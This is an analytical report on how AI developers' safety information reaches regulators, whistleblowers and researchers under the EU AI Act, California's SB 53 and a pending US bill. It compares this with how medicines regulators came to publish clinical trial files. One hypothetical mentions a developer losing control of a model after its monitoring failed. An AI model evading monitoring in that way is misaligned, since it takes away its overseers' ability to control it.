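In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. People can report anonymously, and officials can send them follow-up questions without learning who they are. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of these breaches, but it took effect only on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. People who used the tool before then could report confidentially but could not yet rely on the directive's protection for a breach of the AI Act alone.

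The directive protects more people than SB 53. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and it protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks the lack of protection for relatives in California could deter people in the Bay Area from reporting, because both spouses there often work in AI. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so an employee's remedies depend on the country.

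It also covers only breaches of law, and breaking a promise in the voluntary Code of Practice is not automatically a breach of the Act. An employee would have to connect the broken promise to one of the Act's own duties, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risk.

### The stalled federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced one with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report:

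- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

The bill has no threshold of 50 deaths. It would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement and any member of Congress. SB 53's term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, according to LawAI. Someone who lost their job for making a protected disclosure could get it back with double back pay. An employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration first.

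The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the Senate health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill, to support it. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If the final version leaves out the amendment, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the whistleblower bill in the new Congress.

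### One engineer and five recipients

Suppose a large developer in California publishes a transparency report for a new model, in which it states that classifiers block help with biological weapons for all users. An engineer there knows that the company had already switched the classifiers off for some business customers. The engineer has logs showing this and has found no sign that anyone corrected the report.

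The engineer has reasonable cause to suspect a violation, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If the company also committed to using those classifiers in its framework, it may be violating the framework too. The table shows what protection the engineer would have under California law.

| Recipient | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Yes | Any employee can report a suspected violation; a covered employee can also report a catastrophic danger |
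| Cal OES | Yes, for the suspected violation | It is a government agency, so section 1102.5 applies, but SB 53 does not list it for reports of danger alone |
| EU AI Office | Doubtful | It is not a federal authority, and it is unclear whether "government agency" in section 1102.5 includes foreign ones |
| Journalist | No | Neither section explicitly protects disclosure to the press |
| Researcher | No, with rare exceptions | A university or nonprofit researcher has no official power to investigate |

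The Attorney General is the best choice because the office can sue the company under SB 53, and the engineer would be protected whether or not a court considered them a covered employee. Cal OES is a poorer fit because its reporting form is for critical safety incidents, and a disabled classifier that has caused no known harm probably isn't one.

Scientists at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, are one exception among researchers because they would probably count as part of a federal authority, unlike scientists at its British counterpart.

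If the company switched off the classifiers a month after publishing the report, the statement was true when the company made it, so the engineer would have to rely on the framework or on a later statement that repeated the claim. If the classifiers screened only for insults, SB 53 would not apply, because the misleading statement would not be about catastrophic risk.

Suppose the engineer works in the company's Paris office. Telling the AI Office would be protected if the engineer had reasonable grounds to think that switching off the classifiers breached the Act. The directive would also protect going to a journalist if the engineer had told the authorities and they had taken no appropriate action, usually within three months. Other grounds include an imminent danger to the public or a real risk that the authorities would fail to deal with the breach. A private message to an academic is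 harder to protect, since it is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public.

In both places, then, the people who could explain to the public what the disabled safeguard means are the riskiest ones to tell.

### What employees have disclosed so far

In the best-known dispute, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law offered little protection. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not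 help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The public learned a lot about OpenAI's exit terms from this episode, but not how the company trained its models to be safe. SB 53 now bars developers from using a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. The ban doesn't cover promises never to criticise the company in public, because SB 53 doesn't protect public criticism, though other laws may limit such promises.

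In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden-of-proof rule is meant for disputes like this, where the employer offers another reason. But it would help her only if her objections concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, and child-safety concerns will rarely meet that test. Section 1102.5 could apply if she reasonably believed that the launch would break another law.

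In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings, and that members who rarely engage with the subject called for new rules.

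These statements are evidence of what well-informed people believe about the risk, but they are much less useful for judging mitigations. A reader cannot learn from Hubinger's estimate which of Anthropic's safeguards he thinks would fail, and other experts with the same information could give a very different number. A statement that a company disabled a particular classifier for certain customers in March would be narrower and less alarming, but a regulator could check it against the logs. Public statements from insiders have mostly expressed beliefs about the risk rather than specific claims like this one.

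Employees may know more than their public statements reveal. They have reason to speak generally, because a precise account of a safeguard would probably disclose confidential information, while a warning about the industry would not. Some may have given precise accounts to California's Attorney General, since whistleblower reports to that office are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Secrets, partial views and missing outcomes

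Employees who describe a safety method risk being sued for revealing trade secrets, which can include a classifier's training data or the reward behind a model's refusals. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore lack this immunity even if SB 53 protects them from retaliation. Under the EU directive, disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the person meets the directive's conditions and had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

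In the case above, the engineer can avoid most of this risk by sending only the logs that record when the classifiers were off. These would prove the company's statement false without revealing how the classifiers work. An employee who discloses only what the law protects will usually tell officials whether a mitigation was in use, but much less about how the company built it.

An employee may also see only part of the system. The business customers in the example might be vetted vaccine laboratories, for whom the company replaced the automatic classifiers with human review. An engineer who didn't know this could honestly believe that the report was false. The reasonable cause standard protects employees who make such mistakes, and it should, because few employees could ever be certain. But officials still have to check the claim against records and other witnesses before treating it as a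 finding about the safeguard.

It is also unclear what officials will do with a good report. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Employees considering a report cannot look up what happened to earlier whistleblowers.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. The requirement does not mention reports from other employees under section 1102.5, so the count may miss some people who reported a false statement about a safeguard. A low count could mean that developers are keeping their promises, that few employees know their rights or that most are afraid to use them.

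## Who can read the confidential files

A growing number of documents about AI developers' safety methods are closed to the public. Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office and risk summaries to Cal OES, engineers can report disabled safeguards to California's Attorney General, and CAISI and UK AISI do not publish most of what they learn from testing. Each authority has its own secrecy rules, and some of these rules are more open to dispute than others.

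Laws on access to government records cover only documents that an authority has. Under the Code of Practice, the detailed description of a developer's mitigations stays in the developer's files until the AI Office asks for it. Until then, nobody can get it from the Commission.

### The rules that keep the files closed

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including what developers send to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists trade secrets, intellectual property and national security among the interests they should protect. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds that anyone who receives information from the Code's documentation form must keep it confidential and secure it against cyberattack.

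Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the information they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A researcher who waits years for a training method to lose its commercial value may therefore find that the Commission has deleted the document.

A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies, because regulators face the undefined test of strict necessity while a company can often block access just by asserting confidentiality. The critique predates the AI Office's first requests by more than a year, so it could not draw on the office's own practice. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has since addressed part of this criticism. Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and describe every redaction.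 If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These rules don't apply to a Model Report in the office's files if no such proceedings are open.

Article 78 binds officials to confidentiality, but the public can still request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. An institution must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, a ground listed in Better Regulation's *Article 4 Exceptions* (2001). It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure", as quoted in an EU judgment on BAILII.

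A description of refusal training could be withheld on all three grounds, because attackers might use it, rivals might copy it, and the AI Office might be investigating the developer. A researcher could argue that the public has an overriding interest in knowing whether safeguards against biological weapons work. That argument can defeat the commercial ground but not the public security ground, which has no such override. The title of a legal study of the override, *Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*, suggests that it has done little to help people who request documents.

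Two points in the regulation favour requesters. As the UK's Information Rights Tribunal quotes it, the institution must consult the company when it is unclear whether an exception applies, but the institution makes the decision. An exception also lasts only as long as the content justifies it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports, covered employees' reports and summaries of risk from internal use from the California Public Records Act, with no public-interest test. Cal OES must also limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff "with a specific need to know". The exemption seems to cover incident reports that members of the public file with Cal OES too, so a researcher who reports a model can publish their own copy but can't read other people's reports.

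CAISI is a federal body, so the Freedom of Information Act applies to it. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Companies used to have to show that disclosure would probably cause them substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Now a company only needs to show that it normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that hands over an unreleased model under a negotiated agreement should easily meet both conditions. Requesters have a slightly better chance of obtaining CAISI's own test results, because the centre produced them, but it can withhold results that are classified or would reveal what the company supplied.

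UK AISI is part of a government department, so it falls under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials must weigh the public interest before using section 43 to withhold trade secrets or information whose release would harm commercial interests. In principle, that makes UK AISI more open than Cal OES. But section 41 separately protects information supplied in confidence if releasing it would be a breach the supplier could sue over, and it has no balancing test of the same kind. A developer's internal guidance on what its classifiers should block would probably fall under section 41.

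### What has happened to requests

In the most prominent request in the United States, Protect Democracy asked for the White House testing framework, and the government refused to release it. A developer's account of its safeguards would be even harder to obtain, because Exemption 4 would probably protect it too.

In December 2025, a researcher asked the European Commission for documents on how outside experts and organisations had contributed to the Code of Practice. The Commission had 15 working days to answer, extended the deadline and then missed it. In February 2026 it asked him to narrow the request to 15 documents. He replied that the limit had no basis in EU law and named the documents he wanted, including hundreds of responses to drafts of the Code. The Commission later sent several batches of files. The researcher waited months for files on how the rules were written, even though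 they contained no developer's test results.

Neither request was for a Model Report. If anyone has asked the AI Office for one, the answer has not attracted public attention. The closest precedent comes from another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess the risks their services create and report to the Commission each year. A journalist asked the Commission for the first such report from the social media platform X. According to the European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, the Commission refused, citing a general presumption that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation.

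The Ombudswoman found maladministration. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that she objected to the Commission's refusal to examine that report individually. She rejected the Commission's arguments that it could not judge what was commercially sensitive and that the journalist was pursuing a private interest. Her recommendation was not binding, however, and the Commission did not follow it. By then, more than a year had passed since the complaint.

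Someone asking for a Model Report would have a weaker case than the journalist did. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* explains that the Ombudsman relied on the Digital Services Act's requirement that platforms eventually publish their reports. The AI Act has no such requirement for Model Reports, and the Code requires a public summary only where necessary to manage risk. The Commission could therefore argue that a presumption of secrecy is more justified for Model Reports than it was for X's report. A requester would do better to ask for particular passages, such as the list of mitigations without their design, than for the whole document.

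### Routes that do not depend on a request

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law sets no deadline within the year. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to publish the report, but the Public Records Act exemption doesn't cover it, so anyone should be able to get a copy.

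Cal OES's yearly report may be very short. California has few frontier developers, and if Cal OES wrote that one of them had lost control of a model because its monitoring failed, many readers would guess which. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The first edition could report no incidents, since the state decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. The report doesn't cover the summaries of risk from internal use, so nothing in SB 53 makes them public.

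The number of incidents in California's report could shrink further. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. Developers that follow it then count as complying, even if the federal rule doesn't require them to report to the state. Incidents reported only to federal authorities would be missing from California's report, and researchers would have to seek information about them under federal law.

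Authorities can also pass files to each other. Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause allowing this doesn't mention internal-use summaries. In the EU, national authorities get documentation through the AI Office, and Article 78 also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements. Each official who receives a file this way takes on a duty to keep it secret.

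Companies that build on a model are the only private parties with a standing right to information from the file. They can ask the developer for more than the standard items if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits. A signatory to the Code normally has to answer within 14 days. OpenAI takes requests for documentation through a web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. A university lab building a real product on the model could use this right. But under the Code's form, these companies don't get the entries on training, and a developer can refuse further details to protect its trade secrets.

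The EU's scientific panel gives academics a way in, though a narrow one. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* states that the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how they can see a developer's documents:

1. The Commission appoints a member as rapporteur, the person who leads a particular task, with two contributors.
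2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60, authorises the rapporteur to request the documents.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without them and that the request goes no further than necessary.
4. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets, normally within two weeks, and the Commission asks the developer for the documents.
5. The rapporteur and contributors read them for a limited time, after the rapporteur has promised to use them only for that task.

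57 panel members could vote on a request without reading the answer. The panel's opinions and recommendations are public unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. A majority of the panel must support any alert to the AI Office about a dangerous model, and the regulation doesn't list these alerts among the documents that must be published online.

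The Digital Services Act entitles qualified researchers to publicly accessible platform data that they need to study systemic risks. The Commission found that X had broken this rule, partly through slow reviews and tight quotas, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right against AI developers.

Court cases may reveal more than any of these routes, as California's suit against OpenAI could if it goes to trial. In EU proceedings that could lead to a fine, only the accused company has a right to the Commission's file, and only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. If the Commission relied on one developer's documents in a case against another, the accused company would see them with the business secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts working for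 it could normally read them in full, but couldn't share the contents, even with their client. Any final decision might be more useful to outsiders, since the procedural rules let companies mark business secrets in it, which implies that the Commission expects to publish the rest. Mondaq also expects authorities to publicise some enforcement measures against named companies.

| Document | Holder | Permitted readers | Route to the public | First expected public output |
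|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Developer; AI Office after a request | AI Office and national officials; some entries for companies building on the model | Developer's choice; access request | None scheduled |
| Model Report | AI Office | Officials; appointed panel members and outside experts where needed | Developer's summary, if necessary; access request | None scheduled |
| EU serious incident report | AI Office; sometimes national authorities | Officials | Access request | None scheduled |
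| Summary of risk from internal use | Cal OES | Staff with a specific need to know | None under SB 53 | None |
| Critical safety incident report | Cal OES | Cal OES; officials and legislators to whom the state sends it | Anonymised yearly report | From 1 January 2027 |
| Covered employee's report | California Attorney General | The same kinds of recipient | Anonymised yearly report | From 1 January 2027 |
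| US test results | CAISI | Its staff and other government testers; the developer gets feedback | The centre's or developer's own publications; freedom-of-information request | None scheduled |
| UK test results | UK AISI | Its staff; the developer gets feedback | The institute's own publications; freedom-of-information request | Some already public; no fixed schedule |

### Following one fact

Suppose a developer used 40,000 examples, most of them written by another model, to train its model to refuse dangerous requests. It did this late in post-training, with a reward that penalized a dangerous answer twice as heavily as a needless refusal. A researcher at the University of Vienna wants these details because she studies why refusals fail in some languages.

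The developer's safety team knows all of it, but an employee who told her would have little legal protection.

The AI Office probably knows less about the training than the safety team does. The Code's form recommends about 400 words for the whole training process and 200 for the reasons behind key choices. Its sample entry covers post-training in one sentence, which says the model was trained on a dataset of human preferences to align it with human values. A developer following that sample might mention refusals but leave out the 40,000 examples and the reward. The Model Report requires only a high-level description of training, though the office could request the developer's detailed file. If the researcher applied for any of these documents, the Commission would probably refuse on commercial grounds.

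Outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate the model could learn as much as the developer's own employees. Under the 2026 procedural rules, the Commission can demand access to the weights and the developer's internal systems, including all the access those employees have. The researcher could apply to become one of these experts, or to join the scientific panel when it next recruits. She would have to keep what she learned secret, so she could not use it in a paper on refusals.

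Companies building on the model learn only a little about the developer's safety methods from the form. They can see the types of data the developer used, including a box for synthetic data that the developer created or commissioned. A ticked box would show that the developer used synthetic data somewhere in training, but not whether it used the data to train the model to refuse requests.

Cal OES most likely doesn't know any of this, because the filings it requires from developers don't have to describe refusal training. The Attorney General would learn it only by demanding records in an investigation. The researcher could read those records if they became exhibits in open court. This is the only way she might learn it against the developer's wishes, and it depends on something having gone badly wrong first.

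CAISI and UK AISI may know how reliable the refusals are, perhaps better than anyone else outside the company. The published accounts of their 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention reward settings for refusal training. The researcher could ask UK AISI for its test results by language. She might get a partial answer, and this request is more promising than asking for the training method. Otherwise, her best chance is that the developer publishes a paper.

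### Whether private knowledge reaches researchers anyway

A regulator can share what it learned from a file without releasing it. If the AI Office had read ten accounts of refusal training, it could advise developers to test refusals in more languages, or add a request to the Code for results with each safeguard switched off. Researchers would then know which weaknesses the regulator considers common, but not which developers have them.

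With so few developers, this works best for methods that several of them already use. If only one company had found a cheap way to make refusals withstand attack, guidance recommending it would reveal that company's secret, which Article 78 protects. Guidance is therefore likely to lag behind the best private practice.

There is little evidence so far that any of this happens. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, before developers owed any Model Reports, so its list of mitigations cannot reflect what those reports contain. The AI Office has been sending binding requests only since August 2026. Its capacity is also limited. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before it could send such requests. In California, the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations concern which models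 and companies SB 53 should cover, not which mitigations work.

The 2025 tests, which led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair their safeguards, are still the clearest examples of private findings having an effect. Other researchers learned that the flaws had existed but did not learn enough about the repairs to copy them.

Members of the scientific panel could bring knowledge from the files into their own research more informally. A member who reads in a developer's file that a popular safety technique failed at scale can't publish or cite the result. They may well stop working on the technique, though, without being able to tell colleagues why.

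## How medicines regulators opened their files

Medicines regulators used to keep companies' files about as confidential as the AI Office now keeps Model Reports. Since 2010, European and Canadian regulators have begun to publish a large part of what drug companies send them. They did so partly under pressure from researchers who had obtained files early and found that doctors were relying on selected evidence that favored the drugs.

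### What a drug company files

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to convince a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), that the drug works and is acceptably safe. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, in which some patients get the drug and others get a placebo. The company also has to explain how it manufactures the drug.

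The main document for each trial is the clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages. It has the same sections as a journal paper but adds the trial's protocol, the plan for analysing the data and many more tables (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012, *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*).

The FDA makes it hard for a company to report only its best results. The company must register every trial it intends to use in an application and specify in advance how it will analyse the results. It then reports the results using those methods and submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves.

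Journals had no comparable check. A company could leave a disappointing trial unpublished, or publish it and lead with a different measurement that looked good. Journal papers also leave out much of what study reports include. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports a German comparison of documents on the same set of drug assessments. Study reports gave complete information on 90% of the required items about methods and outcomes, while journal papers did so on 46%.

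### What the antidepressant files showed

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, measured how much journal accounts of antidepressant trials differed from the FDA's files. They collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews of the four newer drugs were on the FDA's website. The researchers got reviews of the eight older ones from colleagues who had obtained paper copies through freedom-of-information requests.

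The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers recorded whether the FDA had judged it positive on the outcome the company had chosen in advance. They then searched for a matching journal article and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none. When there was an article, they recorded the result it presented as its main one.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
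|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published paper would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials, published or not, to be positive.

The researchers also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average result on the drug and on the placebo, divided by how much patients' results vary. The overall effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was inflated by 32%. If patients' scores on a depression scale typically varied by 8 points, the drugs' advantage over the placebo would be 3.3 points in the journals and 2.5 in the FDA's data. The journals' effect sizes were inflated for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

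The antidepressants still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, but by less than in the published trials. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the negative trials or journals had rejected them. The problem was not limited to depression, as *Reporting bias in medical research*, a literature review, found examples of reporting bias in 40 medical conditions.

Selective reporting of antidepressant trials has since declined. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison of journal articles with FDA data for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so the published effect was about a fifth larger. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials. Trial registration became a requirement in 2005, after the older drugs were approved, and a US law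 of 2007 made companies report results. The researchers can't show that these rules caused the improvement, and four drugs of one class are a small sample.

### The fight over Tamiflu

The antidepressant study used the regulator's reviews, while the dispute over Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, was about the company's own trial reports. Governments had stockpiled Tamiflu for a pandemic, partly because they believed it would prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. Doshi and colleagues trace most of these claims to one analysis of ten company trials, published in 2003. The FDA knew about those trials, had concluded that they did not show fewer complications, and required Roche to say so on the label. Other parts of the US government still bought the drug based on the stronger claims.

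Researchers from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, wanted to check the ten trials. Most of what followed comes from Doshi and colleagues' account, which is one side's version but quotes Roche's letters:

1. In October 2009, Roche declined to share the data because another research group was already using its study reports.
2. Roche then offered access under a contract that would have kept the data secret, along with the existence of the contract. The reviewers refused to sign.
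3. In December 2009, after the reviewers raised their concerns in the medical journal *The BMJ*, Roche publicly promised the full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days".
4. In 2010, it supplied about 3,200 pages, which were only parts of those reports.
5. In 2011, EMA released tens of thousands of pages in response to a request. It did not have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.
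6. In April 2011, Roche told the reviewers that they had all the detail they needed, and that assessing medicines was the role of regulators.
7. GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug called Relenza, handed over its reports in early 2013. Roche had done the same by September.

The whole campaign took four and a half years, according to Torjesen's *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (2014). The reviewers then posted the complete set of reports online for anyone to download (CEBM, *Complete set of 107 full clinical study reports are made available*, 2014).

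The reviewers had already learned from the incomplete files that some trials had recorded serious adverse events that the published versions did not mention. They had also learned how many trials existed.

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used the full reports to analyse 20 trials of Tamiflu and 26 of Relenza. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions or serious complications, and it made nausea and vomiting more common. Taken as a preventive, it reduced the risk of symptomatic flu by about 3 percentage points. England's health department had spent £424 million on the drug in seven years.

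Full access to the files did not settle whether Tamiflu prevents pneumonia, because no trial had measured it properly. Patients on Tamiflu reported pneumonia less often, but no trial had defined it, and in the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form the difference could have been due to chance.

Roche rejected the review's conclusions and called its methods "often unclear and inappropriate". The main challenge came from *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015), which reanalysed nine trials using data on individual patients. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those on the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on the placebo. According to the study's acknowledgements, reproduced in CEBM (2015), Roche funded it through an unrestricted grant to a foundation, and neither had a role in the analysis. Three of the Cochrane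 reviewers replied that the study only reinterpreted data that were already public.

The disagreement is largely about whether to count everyone treated or only those who had influenza. A drug that attacks the influenza virus can benefit only people who have influenza, which is a reason to count them alone. But doctors often have to prescribe before they know whether a patient has influenza, so the average over everyone treated is closer to what a stockpile would achieve. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a later and larger analysis, included only confirmed cases and still found no significant reduction in hospital admissions, although the industry-sponsored trials alone did suggest one.

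Jefferson also sued Roche in the United States, alleging that false claims had led the government to spend about $1.5 billion on the drug. He moved to drop the case in July 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hoffmann-La Roche Whistleblower Drops Tamiflu Fraud Suit* (2023).

After regulators opened their files, people still disagreed, but they now argued about how to analyse the evidence rather than whether it existed, and anyone with the skills could join in.

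### How the regulators opened up

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) changed first, under pressure from the European Ombudsman, who had treated its repeated refusals to release documents as maladministration. In 2010 the agency adopted a new policy on document requests. By 2014 it had released more than 1.9 million pages, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*.

That policy, like the access law that researchers might use to ask for a Model Report, depends on somebody making a request. Policy 0070, which took effect in January 2015, commits EMA to publish clinical reports without one. Its history is uneven:

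| Date | What EMA did |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Published the first reports |
| December 2018 | Suspended publication while it dealt with Brexit |
| 2020 | Resumed for Covid-19 medicines only |
| September 2023 | Restarted for medicines with new active substances |
| May 2025 | Extended the policy to other new applications and major new uses of existing medicines |

For medicines unrelated to Covid-19, the pause lasted almost five years. Fernández López (2024), in *Legacy procedures*, attributes it to EMA's Brexit contingency plan. When the policy restarted, EMA told companies that it had no plans to collect reports on medicines authorised during the pause, according to Certara's *Recap of EMA's Policy 0070 restart webinar*, but by November 2024 it was proposing to deal with that backlog too. EMA had never repealed the policy, but had used its staff for other work. An AI Office with too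 few safety experts could easily make the same choice.

EMA now has 120 days to publish clinical data after its scientific committee gives an opinion on a medicine, according to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*. The policy also covers medicines that the committee rejected and applications that companies withdrew, which matters because negative results are the most likely to go missing. It does not cover generic medicines.

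Health Canada used to release trial data only if the company agreed, even when someone filed a formal request. A 2014 law gave it new powers to disclose data, and in March 2019 it opened an online portal. By late 2020 it had published data on 75 drugs and 15 medical devices, according to *Transparency too little, too late?*. The agency withholds the forms that record what happened to individual patients.

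In the United States, the FDA publishes its own reviews of approved drugs, which made the antidepressant studies possible. Other documents are available on request, but Doshi and colleagues warned that a request could take months or years. An FDA pilot project to publish companies' trial reports stopped, but since 2025 the agency has also published letters rejecting applications. Unlike trial reports, these letters show what the regulator found unconvincing.

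### Commercial secrets and redaction

Drug companies objected to the change, and two of them took EMA to court. According to *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*, companies feared that a rival could copy a study report and use it to win approval for its own product in another country.

In the first case, a competitor asked EMA for a study report on Translarna, a medicine made by PTC Therapeutics, and EMA agreed to release it. PTC argued that the law should presume such reports are confidential. MSD Animal Health made almost the same argument about toxicology reports. The EU's General Court ruled against PTC in February 2018 and also ruled against MSD. In September 2019, Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, sided with the companies. Bore (2020) says in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents lodged* that this surprised many observers.

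The Court of Justice disagreed with its adviser and dismissed both appeals on 22 January 2020. It held that no general presumption of confidentiality protected the reports. A company that wants to keep a passage secret must show that releasing it would cause concrete harm to its commercial interests, and neither company had done so. EMA summarised the position as transparency being the rule, with narrow exceptions.

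The rulings would help an AI Office that wanted to release part of a Model Report over a developer's objections, but they are less help to a researcher whose request the Commission has refused. In both court cases, the regulator had decided to release documents and the company was trying to stop it, so the court did not have to decide whether a regulator could choose secrecy. The Commission relied on a general presumption against disclosure when it withheld X's risk report. The court's insistence on concrete harm is still a good argument against vague claims of confidentiality.

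Under Policy 0070, the company proposes redactions and justifies each one, and EMA accepts a redaction only if it finds the justification adequate. When the policy restarted in 2023, the agency repeated that it wanted commercial redactions kept to a minimum. The company must also anonymise patients' data while keeping the report useful for research. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the developer decides what to redact, and nobody routinely checks its decisions.

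### How much outsiders have used the files

Few researchers appear to have worked through the files. In 2012, Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other groups that had based a systematic review mostly on regulatory documents. They blamed the size of the reports, the difficulty of getting them and researchers' unfamiliarity with them. Ferran and Nevitt (2019), in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, write that academics have increasingly used study reports in recent years. The number of pages released is a poor measure of how much research uses them, because the person requesting them may be a competitor, as in PTC's case.

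Disclosure mattered even when only a few people used the files. The Tamiflu review had twelve authors and covered more than 160,000 pages of regulatory documents. In another case, GlaxoSmithKline agreed during a lawsuit in 2004 to post details of all its trials online. Outside researchers then combined results on its diabetes drug Avandia, and their analyses increasingly pointed to heart problems. EMA suspended the drug in 2010. Doshi and colleagues call the disclosure of unpublished results critical to finding the harm.

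Publishing the files may also change companies' behaviour before anyone reads them. A company that expects outsiders to compare its journal papers with its study reports has less to gain from a flattering paper. The smaller inflation for newer antidepressants fits that explanation, though better journals and the registration rules could also explain it.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

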